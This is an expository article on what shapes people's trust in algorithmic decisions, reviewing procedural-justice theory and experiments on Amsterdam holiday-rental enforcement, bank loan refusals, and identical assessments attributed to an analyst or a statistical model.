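# Who judges an algorithmic result and how it is calculated: what people's trust depends on

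## The judge, the calculation and the idea of a fair procedure

An algorithmic result is a score, ranking or decision that a computer produces by applying a procedure to data. For example, search engines rank web pages, banks score loan applicants, cities flag homes whose owners may be breaking rental rules, and public leaderboards rank AI models. The judge is the person, group or machine that evaluates the items or people. The calculation is the rule, model or formula that turns evaluations or data into the result. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science have studied why people accept some of these results and reject others. People may be persuaded by the judge, the calculation or something else, such as whether the result suits them.

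### A ranking with three judges

Suppose three judges score three items, A, B and C, out of ten. One judge gives them 10, 7 and 1, and the other two each give 6, 7 and 5. If the organiser averages the scores, A wins with about 7.3, ahead of B with 7 and C with about 3.7.

The organiser now keeps the same judges and scores but counts rank points, giving two points to a judge's favourite, one to the runner-up and none to the item in last place. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. A collects 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, B collects 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and C collects none. B wins, although no judge has changed their mind. Averaging counts the full strength of one judge's preference for A, whereas rank points record only the order, so two mild preferences for B outweigh one strong preference for A. Arithmetic cannot determine which method is better, because that depends on whether a 10 from one judge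 means the same as a 10 from another.

The organiser can also go back to averaging and replace the judge who loved A with a model that scores A 6, B 8 and C 5. A then averages 6, B about 7.3 and C 5, so B wins again, this time because the judge changed.

| Panel | Winner by average | Winner by rank points |
|---|---|---|
| Three original judges | A | B |
| Model in place of the judge who favoured A | B | B |

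With the model on the panel, both calculations pick B. So the effect of changing the calculation depends on who is judging, which statisticians call an interaction. The table also shows why a complaint can be hard to interpret. The maker of A has a motive to object to both the model and rank points, since either one makes A lose the prize. An objection driven by outcome favourability, meaning whether a decision went the way a person wanted, can look like a principled view about judges or formulas.

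The judge and the calculation are harder to tell apart when one program does both jobs, as when a bank's model reads a loan application and returns a decision. The bank can still change one without the other. It can change the judge by giving the final decision to a loan officer who sees the model's output, or change the calculation by leaving the decision to the program but replacing its statistical model with a checklist of rules.

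A fully automated decision takes effect with no human acting on the individual case, while in a hybrid decision a human and an algorithm both take part. Under advisory control, the algorithm makes a suggestion and a human decides. Under supervisory control, the algorithm decides and a human monitors it and may step in, checking either every decision or only those where the algorithm's confidence is low. The phrase "a human in the loop" covers all of these arrangements, so it is too vague to test. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found only a few earlier studies that compared full automation with a hybrid. Two that used supervisory control detected no significant difference in how fair people thought the process was, and one that used advisory control found a gain in perceived fairness under some conditions.

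### Why procedures matter to people

Psychologists studied how people react to decisions long before computers made many of them. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and several ways of resolving them. The descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that students would not simply pick the system they knew. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that a strong majority thought the fairest method was the one in which advocates for each side presented arguments and a third party decided. Thibaut and Walker distinguished decision control, which is power over the final result, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that go into it. People would give up decision control if they could keep process control. Thibaut and Walker thought the motive was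 practical, since someone who can put their case has a better chance of a good outcome.

That explanation was incomplete, because later experiments found that a chance to speak made a procedure seem fairer even to people who did not expect their words to change anything. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, the psychologists who led the next phase of the research, proposed that people also learn from a procedure where they stand with a group and its authorities. They thought people look for voice (a chance to tell their side), neutrality, signs that the authority means well, and respectful treatment. Tyler and Meares (2014) describe how people infer from their treatment by legal authorities how those authorities see them and the groups to which they belong. This field of research is called procedural justice. Procedural fairness is how fair people find the way someone reached a decision, apart from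 its outcome.

Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) provided survey evidence for the theory from telephone interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their judgments about fairness explained, on average, 24 percent of the variation in satisfaction and in views of the authorities that favourable outcomes and prior expectations had left unexplained. Favourability and expectations added only about 1 percent to what fairness judgments explained. However, Tyler's fairness measure combined the fairness of the outcome with that of the procedure, and a single round of interviews cannot show which opinion came first. People with favourable outcomes also tended to rate outcomes and procedures as fairer, with an average correlation of 0.34.

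Seven things contributed independently to the Chicago residents' sense of a fair process: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, a chance for citizens to state their case, the quality of the decisions, opportunities to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Effort and honesty describe the judge. Quality, correction and freedom from bias could describe a formula just as well. Consistency, which a fixed formula offers most easily, is not among the seven, although four earlier studies had found it to be the main standard. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* reports that public support for courts depended more on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned for people than on how fairly they seemed to make decisions. But all of this evidence concerns human officials, and the public sees their character and reasoning together.

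In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 studies, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) distinguish procedural fairness from three other kinds. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, interpersonal fairness concerns respect for the person, including their privacy, and informational fairness concerns how adequate people find the information and reasons they receive. Explaining a formula may improve informational fairness but still leave people convinced that the procedure is wrong.

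People may also accept a result because of a procedure that only looks fair. MacCoun describes a settlement conference at which lawyers agreed on terms without their clients, and one lawyer warned that the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and seated her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. Visible human oversight, meaning human involvement that the people affected know about, could similarly lead them to accept algorithmic results, whether or not the oversight changes those results.

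### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Procedural justice researchers mainly study the process, while some researchers who study organisations have examined what makes a particular decision-maker seem trustworthy. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reduced a long list of candidate traits to three. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence within a specific domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the decision-maker seems to want to do good to the person relying on them, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person relying on them finds acceptable.

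Mayer and colleagues argue that people can see someone as having ability, benevolence or integrity without seeing the other two. In their example, a would-be mentor may know the profession thoroughly and have a spotless reputation, yet feel no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish these perceptions from trust itself, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone. Trust depends on the perceptions and on how trusting a person is by temperament.

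"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" argues that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody brings that boss bad news. The same reasoning suggests that a formula will not earn trust merely by treating like cases alike. Ability and benevolence apply most naturally to the judge, although people may credit or deny goodwill to the organisation that runs a program. Integrity can also depend on the calculation, because a formula applies principles that people may find unacceptable. People may, for instance, judge a rule about what an applicant did differently from a statistical guess based on what similar people did.

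### Four reasons the judge might matter

If people do care more about the judge than about the calculation, there are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

People may find a judge easier to assess than a formula, because most have a lifetime's practice in sizing up others and almost none in checking a statistical model. Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos developed a related idea, fairness heuristic theory, in which people who face uncertainty use the information they have as a substitute for what they lack. In their experiments, having a voice mattered less to participants who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, though the effect seldom disappeared. If people rely on the judge because a judge is easier to assess, the judge should matter less when ordinary people can follow and check the calculation.

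Another possibility is that people want someone who can consider individual circumstances. Starke and colleagues identify this as the main reason in studies that found a preference for human deciders. Respondents believed that algorithms ignore context and qualitative information. Some participants in the British study *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018) said that "the very idea of an algorithmic system making an important decision" from past data was unfair, while others thought algorithms were impartial by definition. If people do want individual consideration, their preference for a human should be strong in unusual or complicated cases and weak in routine ones. A human who approves whatever the program suggests should also do little to reassure people who know this is happening.

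A third explanation is accountability. Perceived accountability is the belief that someone identifiable must answer for a decision and can be made to correct it. It is closely related to contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision and having it reviewed. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal included correctability among his criteria for a fair procedure in 1980, and it was one of the seven criteria that mattered in Chicago, where only a third of the people Tyler interviewed knew of any body that would hear a complaint. If accountability is what people want, a fully automated decision with a working appeal could satisfy them as well as a human decision would, and a named official with no power to change anything should not satisfy them at all.

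Finally, people may rely on the judge's authority in place of evidence. A patient who cannot evaluate a diagnosis can still notice that a specialist made it. Experiments at Yale in the 1950s, which Mayer and colleagues cite as some of the earliest research on trustworthiness, traced a speaker's credibility to expertise and the lack of a motive to lie. Long before that, Aristotle thought that listeners judge a speaker's intelligence, character and goodwill. Researchers can test this hypothesis especially cleanly by giving people identical content, changing only the name of its source, and measuring whether their opinions change. The hypothesis does not imply that people prefer human judges, because someone who regards computers as objective may defer to a computer.

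### What would count as evidence

Many studies that seem to show that the judge matters more than the calculation varied only the judge. Replacing a human with an algorithm can show that the judge matters, but comparing its effect with that of the calculation requires varying both. Starke and colleagues found fourteen studies that asked whether people see human or algorithmic decisions as fairer. The results went in both directions, and some were null. The review's literature search ended in March 2021, before AI chatbots reached a mass public. Yurrita and colleagues also criticize earlier work for mostly varying one feature at a time.

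Comparing the effects of the judge and the calculation requires a study that varies both, ideally in every combination, and measures their effects on the same scale. The combinations matter because the effect of one can depend on the other. In the worked ranking, anyone who tested the two calculations only with the model on the panel would have concluded that the calculation makes no difference. Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, based on a plan to detect illegal holiday rentals in Amsterdam. It combined two kinds of decision-maker, two kinds of model and two sources of data, for a total of eight versions.

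It was a vignette experiment, in which people react to short descriptions that differ only in the features under test. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a difference in the answers must come from the descriptions or from chance. They can also write about a third person, which keeps readers from approving whatever benefits them. The method is less realistic than a field study because participants don't stand to lose a home or a loan. MacCoun defends such simulations by arguing that artificiality makes it uncertain whether a result holds outside the laboratory but doesn't prove it wrong there. Field studies did later confirm the main findings about fair procedures, but each vignette study still needs its own confirmation.

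Many of these experiments report eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains. Suppose four people rate a decision's fairness. Two read about a human judge and answer 5 and 7, and two read about a model and answer 3 and 5. The overall average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. If everyone had given their group's average, 6 or 4, the squared distances would add up to 4. Eta squared is 4/8, or 0.5, so the type of judge explains half the variation. Real values are usually far smaller, and researchers conventionally call 0.01 small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

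A larger eta squared for the judge is still weaker evidence than it looks. MacCoun warns against "horse race" comparisons because the share of variation that a factor explains depends on measurement error, the range over which the factor varies and how prominent it is in the situation. A statistically significant effect of the judge beside a non-significant effect of the calculation also doesn't prove that the two effects differ, since the study may have been too small to detect the second. The researchers have to test the difference itself. The experimenter also chooses the size of each contrast. Everyone notices when a human replaces a machine, but few readers notice when one formula replaces another in a paragraph of description, so an experiment that compares these two changes will show a larger effect for the judge, whatever people would think of the formulas if they understood them.

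## Illegal holiday rentals in Amsterdam: a test of both factors at once

Amsterdam lets residents rent their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year and to no more than four people at a time, and they must notify the city when they do. Neighbours and rental platforms sometimes report homes where these rules seem to have been broken. Enforcement staff cannot investigate every report at once, so the city developed an algorithm that estimates how likely each reported home is to be an illegal rental. The algorithm is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the case.

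The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* describes a process with no automated decisions. Staff use the estimates to choose which reports to investigate first, see which criteria raised or lowered each estimate, and decide whether an owner has broken the rules. The register says the system started in July 2022 and is now out of use, but Yurrita and colleagues report that the city never deployed it because the pandemic delayed data collection. Their research therefore measures reactions to descriptions of such a system, and none of the participants had received a real warning.

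### What 21 landlords asked for

In July and August 2023, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out property for short stays, nine of them in the Netherlands and seven in Spain (*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, 2025). Each read in a news item that their own city had adopted an AI system to help staff investigate reports. They then received a mock warning letter, reproduced in the paper, with their name and address, a possible penalty of up to 21,750 euros and six weeks to object by phone.

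After the interviews, the researchers sorted the answers by ability, benevolence and integrity, the three perceptions in Mayer and colleagues' model of trustworthiness, and inferred which feature of the system each person was reacting to. The interviewers had not asked about these perceptions directly. By the researchers' count, 19 of the 21 interviewees judged ability by who made the decision, and 13 judged benevolence that way. Twenty judged integrity by the basis of the decision, which the researchers recorded as the type of model, and nine judged it by where the data came from.

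The interviewees were fairly optimistic about the AI. Thirteen mentioned its ability to process data, and nine thought it could detect patterns that people miss. But eight saw civil servants as the ones who could correct its errors, and one pointed out that databases go out of date, so "there has to be someone checking." Eight also thought civil servants would be willing to understand the nuances of a case. Only three wanted to know about the people who had built the system.

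When people discussed integrity, they asked for proof. One person with a 35-square-metre flat wondered how its size and a neighbour's complaint could show that the owner had done anything illegal. Others wanted the city to say which rule they had broken. These counts record how many people raised a subject, which is a poor guide to how much it matters to them, but they did suggest that both who judged a result and how it was calculated would affect people's reactions.

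### Eight versions of one warning

Yurrita and colleagues drew hypotheses from the interviews and preregistered them in December 2023, before collecting the data. They recruited 232 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 223 who passed two attention checks. All lived in the Global North. The participants read about a report against the owner of 25 Green Hill Street, who then received a first warning.

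The researchers varied three things. The judge was either an AI system whose evaluation led directly to the letter, or a civil servant who examined the AI's evaluation and used their own judgment before sending the letter (advisory control). The AI either calculated a probability or checked a list of conditions. The data came either from the public register or from a doorbell or street camera. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations.

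The model's output looked quite different from version to version, as shown in the lead researcher's dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025). In the probabilistic versions, more plus signs meant a factor had more influence.

| Data | Probabilistic model | Rule-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | High probability because of street code (+++), anonymous reporter (+++), number of rooms (++), date of residence (+) | Conditions met: very touristic area; complaint from the next-door neighbour; more than two rooms; owner registered elsewhere, with several other properties |
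| Camera | High probability because of suitcases (+++), non-regular residents (+++), visitors at weekends and holidays (++), visitors in working hours (+) | Conditions met: more than 15 suitcases; more than 50 non-regular residents; more than 5 people every half hour at weekends and holidays; more than 3 an hour in working hours |

Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and then how far they agreed that the whole process was fair. The researchers scored all answers from −3 to +3. They predicted that adding the civil servant would raise perceived ability and benevolence, that rules and public data would each raise perceived integrity, and that higher ratings on each of the three qualities would be associated with higher perceived fairness. Testing seven hypotheses makes a false positive more likely, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05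 by seven and required a p-value below about 0.007.

### What moved the ratings

| Perception | What varied | Eta squared | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI alone or AI plus civil servant | 0.32 | Preregistered, significant |
| Benevolence | AI alone or AI plus civil servant | 0.18 | Preregistered, significant |
| Integrity | AI alone or AI plus civil servant | 0.24 | Exploratory, significant |
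| Integrity | Probabilistic or rule-based | −0.004 | Preregistered, not significant |
| Integrity | Public register or camera | 0.008 | Preregistered, not significant |

In every significant case the civil servant raised the ratings. The researchers used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers from lowest to highest and checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. For two groups, the test statistic H converts to eta squared, an estimate of the share of variation explained, as (H − 1)/(n − 2), where n is the number of people. For ability, H was 72.01, which gives 71.01/221, or 0.32. For model type it was 0.06, which gives −0.94/221, or −0.004. A share of variation cannot be negative, but this estimate is because the formula subtracts what chance alone would produce on average, and model type explained less than that.

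The largest number in the table, 0.32, concerns ability and the smallest, −0.004, concerns integrity, so they can't be compared directly. Only the last three rows can be compared directly with one another. The effect of the judge on integrity was exploratory because the researchers had not predicted it, but its p-value was below 0.001 and would easily have passed their strict threshold.

Yurrita and colleagues did not test whether the judge's effect on integrity was larger than the model's, but their figures allow a rough check. With two groups, the square root of H is approximately the number of standard errors between the result and zero, which is about 7.3 for the judge and 0.2 for the model. Each comparison splits the same people roughly in half, so the difference between the two effects has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. The difference of 7.1 is therefore about 5 of these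 larger standard errors from zero, and a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the same rough arithmetic, model type could still explain up to about 2 percent of the variation in integrity, and the data source up to about 6 percent.

The calculation did make some difference in an exploratory regression, where its effect depended on the data source (p = 0.04). On the usual reading of the coefficient, the advantage of rules over probabilities was 0.83 points larger with the public register than with cameras. Yurrita and colleagues infer that people want rule-based decisions only if the data come from an acceptable source. This result would not have survived the 0.007 threshold, and there is another possible explanation. With the public register, the probabilistic version treated an anonymous report as a reason for suspicion, while in the rule-based version the next-door neighbour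 had complained. Readers may have found the case with the neighbour's complaint more convincing. The camera versions contain no such difference.

### From the judge to fairness

Participants who read about the civil servant rated the process 1.25 points fairer than those who read about the AI alone. To find out why, Yurrita and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case perceived ability. This indirect effect is the civil servant's effect on perceived ability multiplied by the rise in fairness that went with each extra point of ability. That rise was about 0.80 points, so a gap of about 1.75 points in ability would give the indirect effect of 1.40 that they report.

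The indirect effect through ability, 1.40, is larger than the total effect of 1.25, so ability can account for the whole effect, which is called complete mediation. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew 500 new samples from their data and repeated the calculation on each. The middle 95 percent of the estimates ran from 1.07 to 1.77. Integrity also gave complete mediation, with an indirect effect of 1.23 and a range from 0.94 to 1.51.

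Ability and integrity cannot be separate routes, though, because 1.40 and 1.23 add up to 2.63, more than twice the effect they are supposed to explain. The researchers analysed each one alone, so both estimates include whatever the two have in common. When they put the three perceptions into one regression, each extra point of ability went with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of integrity with 0.63 more. Benevolence added nothing significant. Together, the three explained 71 percent of the variation in fairness.

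That figure is remarkably high, probably in part because the integrity and fairness questions overlapped. One of the six integrity items asked whether the decision-maker "is fair when identifying illegal holiday rentals", and the fairness question asked whether the process for identifying them was fair. Another integrity item asked whether participants liked the values and purposes behind using this decision-maker, which may be one reason people who agreed with the city's rental policy rated integrity slightly higher.

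The mediation analysis also assumes that opinions of the decision-maker's ability and integrity affected how fair the process seemed. The experiment could not test this direction of cause because it did not randomly assign those opinions, as it did the decision-maker. Someone who disliked the whole process could have marked the decision-maker down on everything. Earlier research on employees and their managers, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, found that views of a manager's trustworthiness and views of fairness influenced each other. The random assignment shows that adding the civil servant made the process seem fairer. It is plausible, but much less certain, that this happened because people thought better of the decision-maker's ability and integrity.

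### Which rule did the owner break?

Almost every interviewee cared about the basis of the decision, but changing the model in the experiment made no difference to perceived integrity. Perhaps people say they want reasons but in practice react to who is deciding. That would strongly support the idea that who judges the result matters more than how it is calculated.

But the rule-based versions never named a rule that the owner had broken. Amsterdam's conditions concern the number of nights, the number of guests and the duty to report. The experiment instead used conditions such as a touristic neighbourhood, more than two rooms and an owner with other properties, and a home could meet all of them without ever having hosted a tourist. Fifteen suitcases are better evidence of illegal rental, but they are not themselves a violation. In their paper on contestability, Yurrita and colleagues distinguish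 a justification, which shows that a decision is appropriate under some norm, from an explanation, which shows how it came about. The interviewees wanted a justification, but both models in the experiment came with an explanation, one using plus signs and the other thresholds or a checklist.

A fairer test would have included a letter saying that the owner had let the home for 41 nights when the limit is 30. The experiment does not show whether readers would have seen much more integrity in that decision or reacted exactly as before.

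The two groups were also in different positions. The interviewees held a letter with their own address on it, and people need to know what they are accused of before they can answer it. The participants in the experiment read about a stranger, and most of them may never have let a home. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that the results might change if all participants had. Using a stranger's case kept self-interest out of the experiment, but it may also have removed one of the main reasons to care about the calculation.

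The interviewees also had about an hour to discuss the system, with an information sheet on its data and workings. Each participant in the experiment saw only one version, so someone who read that a street code contributed three plus signs had no particular reason to think about checklists. Showing people both models side by side would probably have made the difference more noticeable, but it would also have hinted at what the study was about.

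### A human, or a second check?

The effect of the judge is hard to interpret because the versions with a civil servant differed from the fully automated ones in more than the presence of a human. The civil servant had looked at the AI's evaluation and agreed that there were clear signs of an illegal rental, so the owner's case had passed two checks instead of one. The letter also told the owner how to contact the civil servant with questions, while in the fully automated versions it explained how to interact with the AI system. People may have valued the human judgment, the second check or the chance to reach somebody.

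The study compared two ways of using an AI and had no version in which a civil servant decided without one. It therefore cannot show whether people prefer a human to an AI, or whether they would rate the combination above or below a human working alone.

The questionnaire may also have made the judge more prominent than the calculation. Nearly every item on ability, benevolence and integrity named the decision-maker, either as the AI system or as the civil servant using the AI and their own judgment, which repeatedly reminded participants of that difference. None of the items mentioned probabilities or rules. Three of the six ability items were about flexibility or adapting to different circumstances, which interviewees had associated with people. An advantage for the civil servant on those items helps explain why people want a human involved, but it doesn't mean they thought the AI was worse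 at detecting illegal rentals.

Participants rated benevolence below the midpoint of zero on average, even with the civil servant (−0.49, against −1.68 for the AI alone). Yurrita and colleagues suggest this may be because people cannot switch to another provider when dealing with a public agency, or because a warning seemed too harsh. A simpler explanation is the wording of the questions, which asked whether the decision-maker would act in the owner's best interest and go out of its way to help. Hardly anyone expects that from a person whose job is to enforce the rules. Benevolence also did not predict fairness once the regression included ability and integrity. In this setting, at least, people could find the process fairer without thinking the official was on the owner's side.

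The experiment gives a clear answer on whether the judge matters more than the calculation, but only for integrity and only for two calculations that most readers would struggle to tell apart. The preregistered hypotheses did not cover how model type or data affect ability or benevolence, or how they directly affect fairness, which is the outcome that matters most here. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower finding that people see an AI-assisted decision more favourably when a civil servant has the final say. But that evidence comes from a single scenario, and the participants formed their ideas about AI around the end of 2023 or soon after, so ratings of an AI's ability could easily have changed since.

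Yurrita and colleagues expect their result to hold elsewhere only if the human's part in the decision is as meaningful as it was here, where the AI flagged a home and a civil servant decided what to do about it. They suspect this role is one reason their result differs from that of their earlier loan study, in which a human only supervised the AI and oversight had no detectable effect on fairness.

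## Loan applications: explanations, appeals and a supervising human

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) wrote a story about a bank that had refused a loan to a customer called Kim. They recruited 279 people through Prolific and kept the 267 who passed the attention checks. Everyone read that Kim had applied online, given the bank ten pieces of information, including income, credit score and date of birth, and received a refusal by email a few hours later. The researchers told the story in the third person and left out Kim's age and gender to limit the influence of outcome favourability.

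### What participants read about Kim

The story varied in four ways.

| Feature | Version | What participants read |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None | The AI system "uses some of this information" to decide |
| Explanation | Given | A weight for each of the ten factors, such as credit score (−0.15), loan amount (−0.12) and income (−0.09), and three changes, any one of which would have led to approval: a loan 5 percent smaller, an income 10 percent higher, or a "Very Good" credit score |
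| Human oversight | None | The process is "now fully automated", and an AI system evaluates every case |
| Human oversight | Present | The process is "now hybrid". The AI's verdict stands when its confidence is high. When it is low, a human "oversees the decision and makes the final verdict" |
| Appeal | None | Kim cannot request a review, because the bank introduced the AI to handle applications quickly |
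| Appeal | New information | Kim can object and add information, and the same AI system evaluates the application again |
| Appeal | New decision-maker | A human makes "a completely new decision" using the information Kim already gave |
| Purpose of the loan | High stakes | Buying a house |
| Purpose of the loan | Low stakes | Going on holiday |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions, and each participant saw one. The bank's calculation was the same in all of them, so the study could measure the effect of showing people more of the calculation but not the effect of changing it.

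The researchers chose the explanation after a preliminary study in which 58 people compared five kinds. About 43 percent preferred the combination of weights and counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have changed the decision. When the researchers asked all the participants what they would want to contest, 28 named the calculation, meaning the factors or their weights, and ten named the use of an AI as the judge. However, the participants had just spent several minutes reading about factors and weights.

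### Explanations and appeals raised different kinds of fairness

Participants answered on a scale from −3 to 3. Four questions about the information Kim received measured informational fairness. Seven questions based on a scale by the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt measured procedural fairness. They covered whether Kim could express views and influence the outcome, and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, based on accurate factors, open to correction and ethical. Because the researchers were testing eleven hypotheses, they required a p-value below about 0.0045 for statistical significance.

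| Feature | Kind of fairness | F | Partial eta squared | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Informational | 74.21 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |
| Appeal | Procedural | 20.60 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| Human oversight | Procedural | 0.004 | below 0.01 | 0.95 |

F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group, and it is about 1 on average when a factor has no effect. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. For a factor with two versions, it equals F/(F + d), where d is roughly the number of participants minus the number of quantities the analysis estimates. This gives 74.21/(74.21 + 260), or 0.22, for explanations and 0.004/(0.004 + 254), which is practically zero, for oversight.

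The study probably didn't fail to find an effect of oversight only because it was too small. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the data about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. A rough calculation from F suggests that oversight could still explain up to about 2 percent of the variation in procedural fairness. In the rental experiment, adding a civil servant explained 24 percent of the variation in perceived integrity. That is a different measure, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap.

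The effects of explanations, oversight and appeals did not detectably differ between the home loan and the holiday loan, although participants rated the stakes of the home loan higher (1.70 on average, against 0.38 for the holiday loan).

Participants' ratings of procedural and informational fairness both predicted how fair they thought the process was overall. In a regression, each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, and each extra point of informational fairness with 0.27 more. As in the rental study, these figures show only that the opinions are correlated.

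### An appeal to the same machine

If people want a human judge for the sake of accountability, a working appeal should satisfy them too, and the loan study supports this. An appeal improved procedural fairness by about as much when the AI had decided alone as when a human had overseen it. Sending the case back to the same AI with new information worked about as well as sending it to a human (the difference was not significant, p = 0.45). However, participants rated the process as more ethical when a human reviewed the appeal.

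Part of this result comes from the questionnaire itself. One of the seven questions asked about the chance of correction, which is nearly the same as asking whether Kim could appeal, and appeals explained 46 percent of the variation in answers to that question. The comparison bank also explicitly denied Kim a review for the sake of speed, which probably looks worse than saying nothing about appeals.

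Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. The average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a human would decide afresh. Ratings of Kim's influence on the outcome stayed below −1 in all three cases. Thibaut and Walker thought people would give up control of a decision if they could control the evidence, but participants did not feel that one chance to object after a refusal gave Kim control of either.

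### Supervising and deciding

The absence of an oversight effect is odd, given that 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not a human was already overseeing the AI. Thirteen wanted a human to make the final decision every time. But 47 liked the speed of a process without people, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias. One wrote that the process was fair "because it can't be biased because it's AI". Ratings for consistency and lack of bias were slightly lower with a human involved, although no single question showed a significant difference. Opposite reactions to human involvement may have cancelled each other out.

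Yurrita and colleagues suspect that the loan and rental results differ partly because the human only supervised the algorithm in the loan study but made the decision in the rental study. Supervision brought no benefit in the loan study, nor in an experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) in which a human supervised every one of the algorithm's decisions. In the rental study, where the AI only advised a civil servant, participants rated the process 1.25 points fairer.

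In the loan study, Yurrita and colleagues offered a similar explanation. They suggested that people may sort decision-makers into "a human" and "not a human", and that an AI that makes the first prediction puts the whole process in the second group. The rental study conflicts with that version, because the AI evaluated the case first there too. The idea holds only if people sort by who makes the last decision.

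The wording of the loan study makes even this uncertain. Its human made the final decision whenever the AI's confidence was low, but participants never learned whether Kim's application was one of those cases. People who saw the explanation could guess that it was, since a loan 5 percent smaller would have been approved. One participant thought a human who saw this "would have just let it slide". The other participants had no such hint. In the rental study, everyone knew that a civil servant had examined the report. Knowing that a person had looked at this particular case may have raised perceived fairness there, whoever had the final say. Wang and colleagues' result counts against that, because their human looked at every case and perceived fairness did not detectably improve.

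The two studies also asked different questions. Yurrita and colleagues note that Colquitt's scale barely covers whether the decision-maker is suitable, which is partly why they switched to ability, benevolence and integrity. The choice of scale could favour one judge over another. The loan questionnaire asked about consistency and lack of bias, which people often see as strengths of machines, while several of the rental study's questions about ability concerned flexibility, which people associate with humans.

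Differences in the questions cannot explain everything, though. The 1.25-point rise in the rental study was on a single question about how fair the process was. The loan study included a similar question about overall fairness, but the researchers used the ratings only in the regression and did not plan to test whether oversight raised them. They published their data, so anyone could run that test.

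### Simple and complex tasks

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, studied a hybrid with advisory control. In two survey experiments, 109 Dutch public employees rated the procedural justice of managers' decisions about staff. Nagtegaal expected the results to depend on the complexity of the practice, since some practices may suit an algorithm better than others.

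According to a summary by Yurrita and colleagues, having an algorithm advise a human who decides could raise perceived procedural justice for simple tasks. For complex tasks, people preferred this hybrid to a human decision-maker only when the same participants saw both side by side, not when separate groups each rated one. If people value a human who decides, the hybrid should have done best on complex tasks, where there is most to weigh.

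So advisory control is not enough to make a process seem fairer. The benefit depended on the task and on whether people could compare the process with an alternative. The rental study found a large benefit even though each participant saw only one version. Its effect would fit Nagtegaal's pattern if people see checking a report of an illegal rental as simple, but nobody asked them. They could just as plausibly see it as complex, because an official has to decide whether an owner broke the law.

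The comparison is also loose, because Nagtegaal's side-by-side result is for a hybrid against a human working alone, which the rental study did not test. Nagtegaal's sample was also small, and employees judging their managers are in a different position from readers judging a city or a bank.

The advisory and supervisory studies differ in the human's role, whether readers knew that a human had seen the case, the questions asked, and the setting. Being refused a loan is also different from being accused of breaking a rule. To separate the effects of these differences, an experiment could keep Kim's application and the questions the same and compare an AI deciding alone, an AI with a human checking only doubtful cases, an AI with a human checking every case, and a human deciding with the AI's advice. It would also have to tell readers whether the human had looked at Kim's file.

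### Identical assessments from an analyst and a model

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) kept the results the same and changed only the name of the judge, which none of the studies so far had done. Their participants were 179 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw ten loan applicants, one at a time, with an assessment of how likely the applicant was to repay. Some participants were told that the assessments came from a "credit analyst", and others that they came from a "statistical model". Participants guessed whether each assessment was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and then rated the assessment.

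Mok and colleagues designed four of the ten assessments to be wrong, each predicting that someone who repaid would default. These errors were split evenly between men and women in the unbiased version, but all four concerned women in the biased version. The analyst and the model made the same errors.

At the end, participants rated the model lower on all four questions. Mok and colleagues measured the gaps in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. The model scored 0.27 lower on accuracy, 0.33 on fairness, 0.41 on how well participants understood the predictions, and 0.53 on whether their own bank should use it. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The gap in understanding is the most surprising, because participants had the same information about both and no explanation of how either one reasoned.

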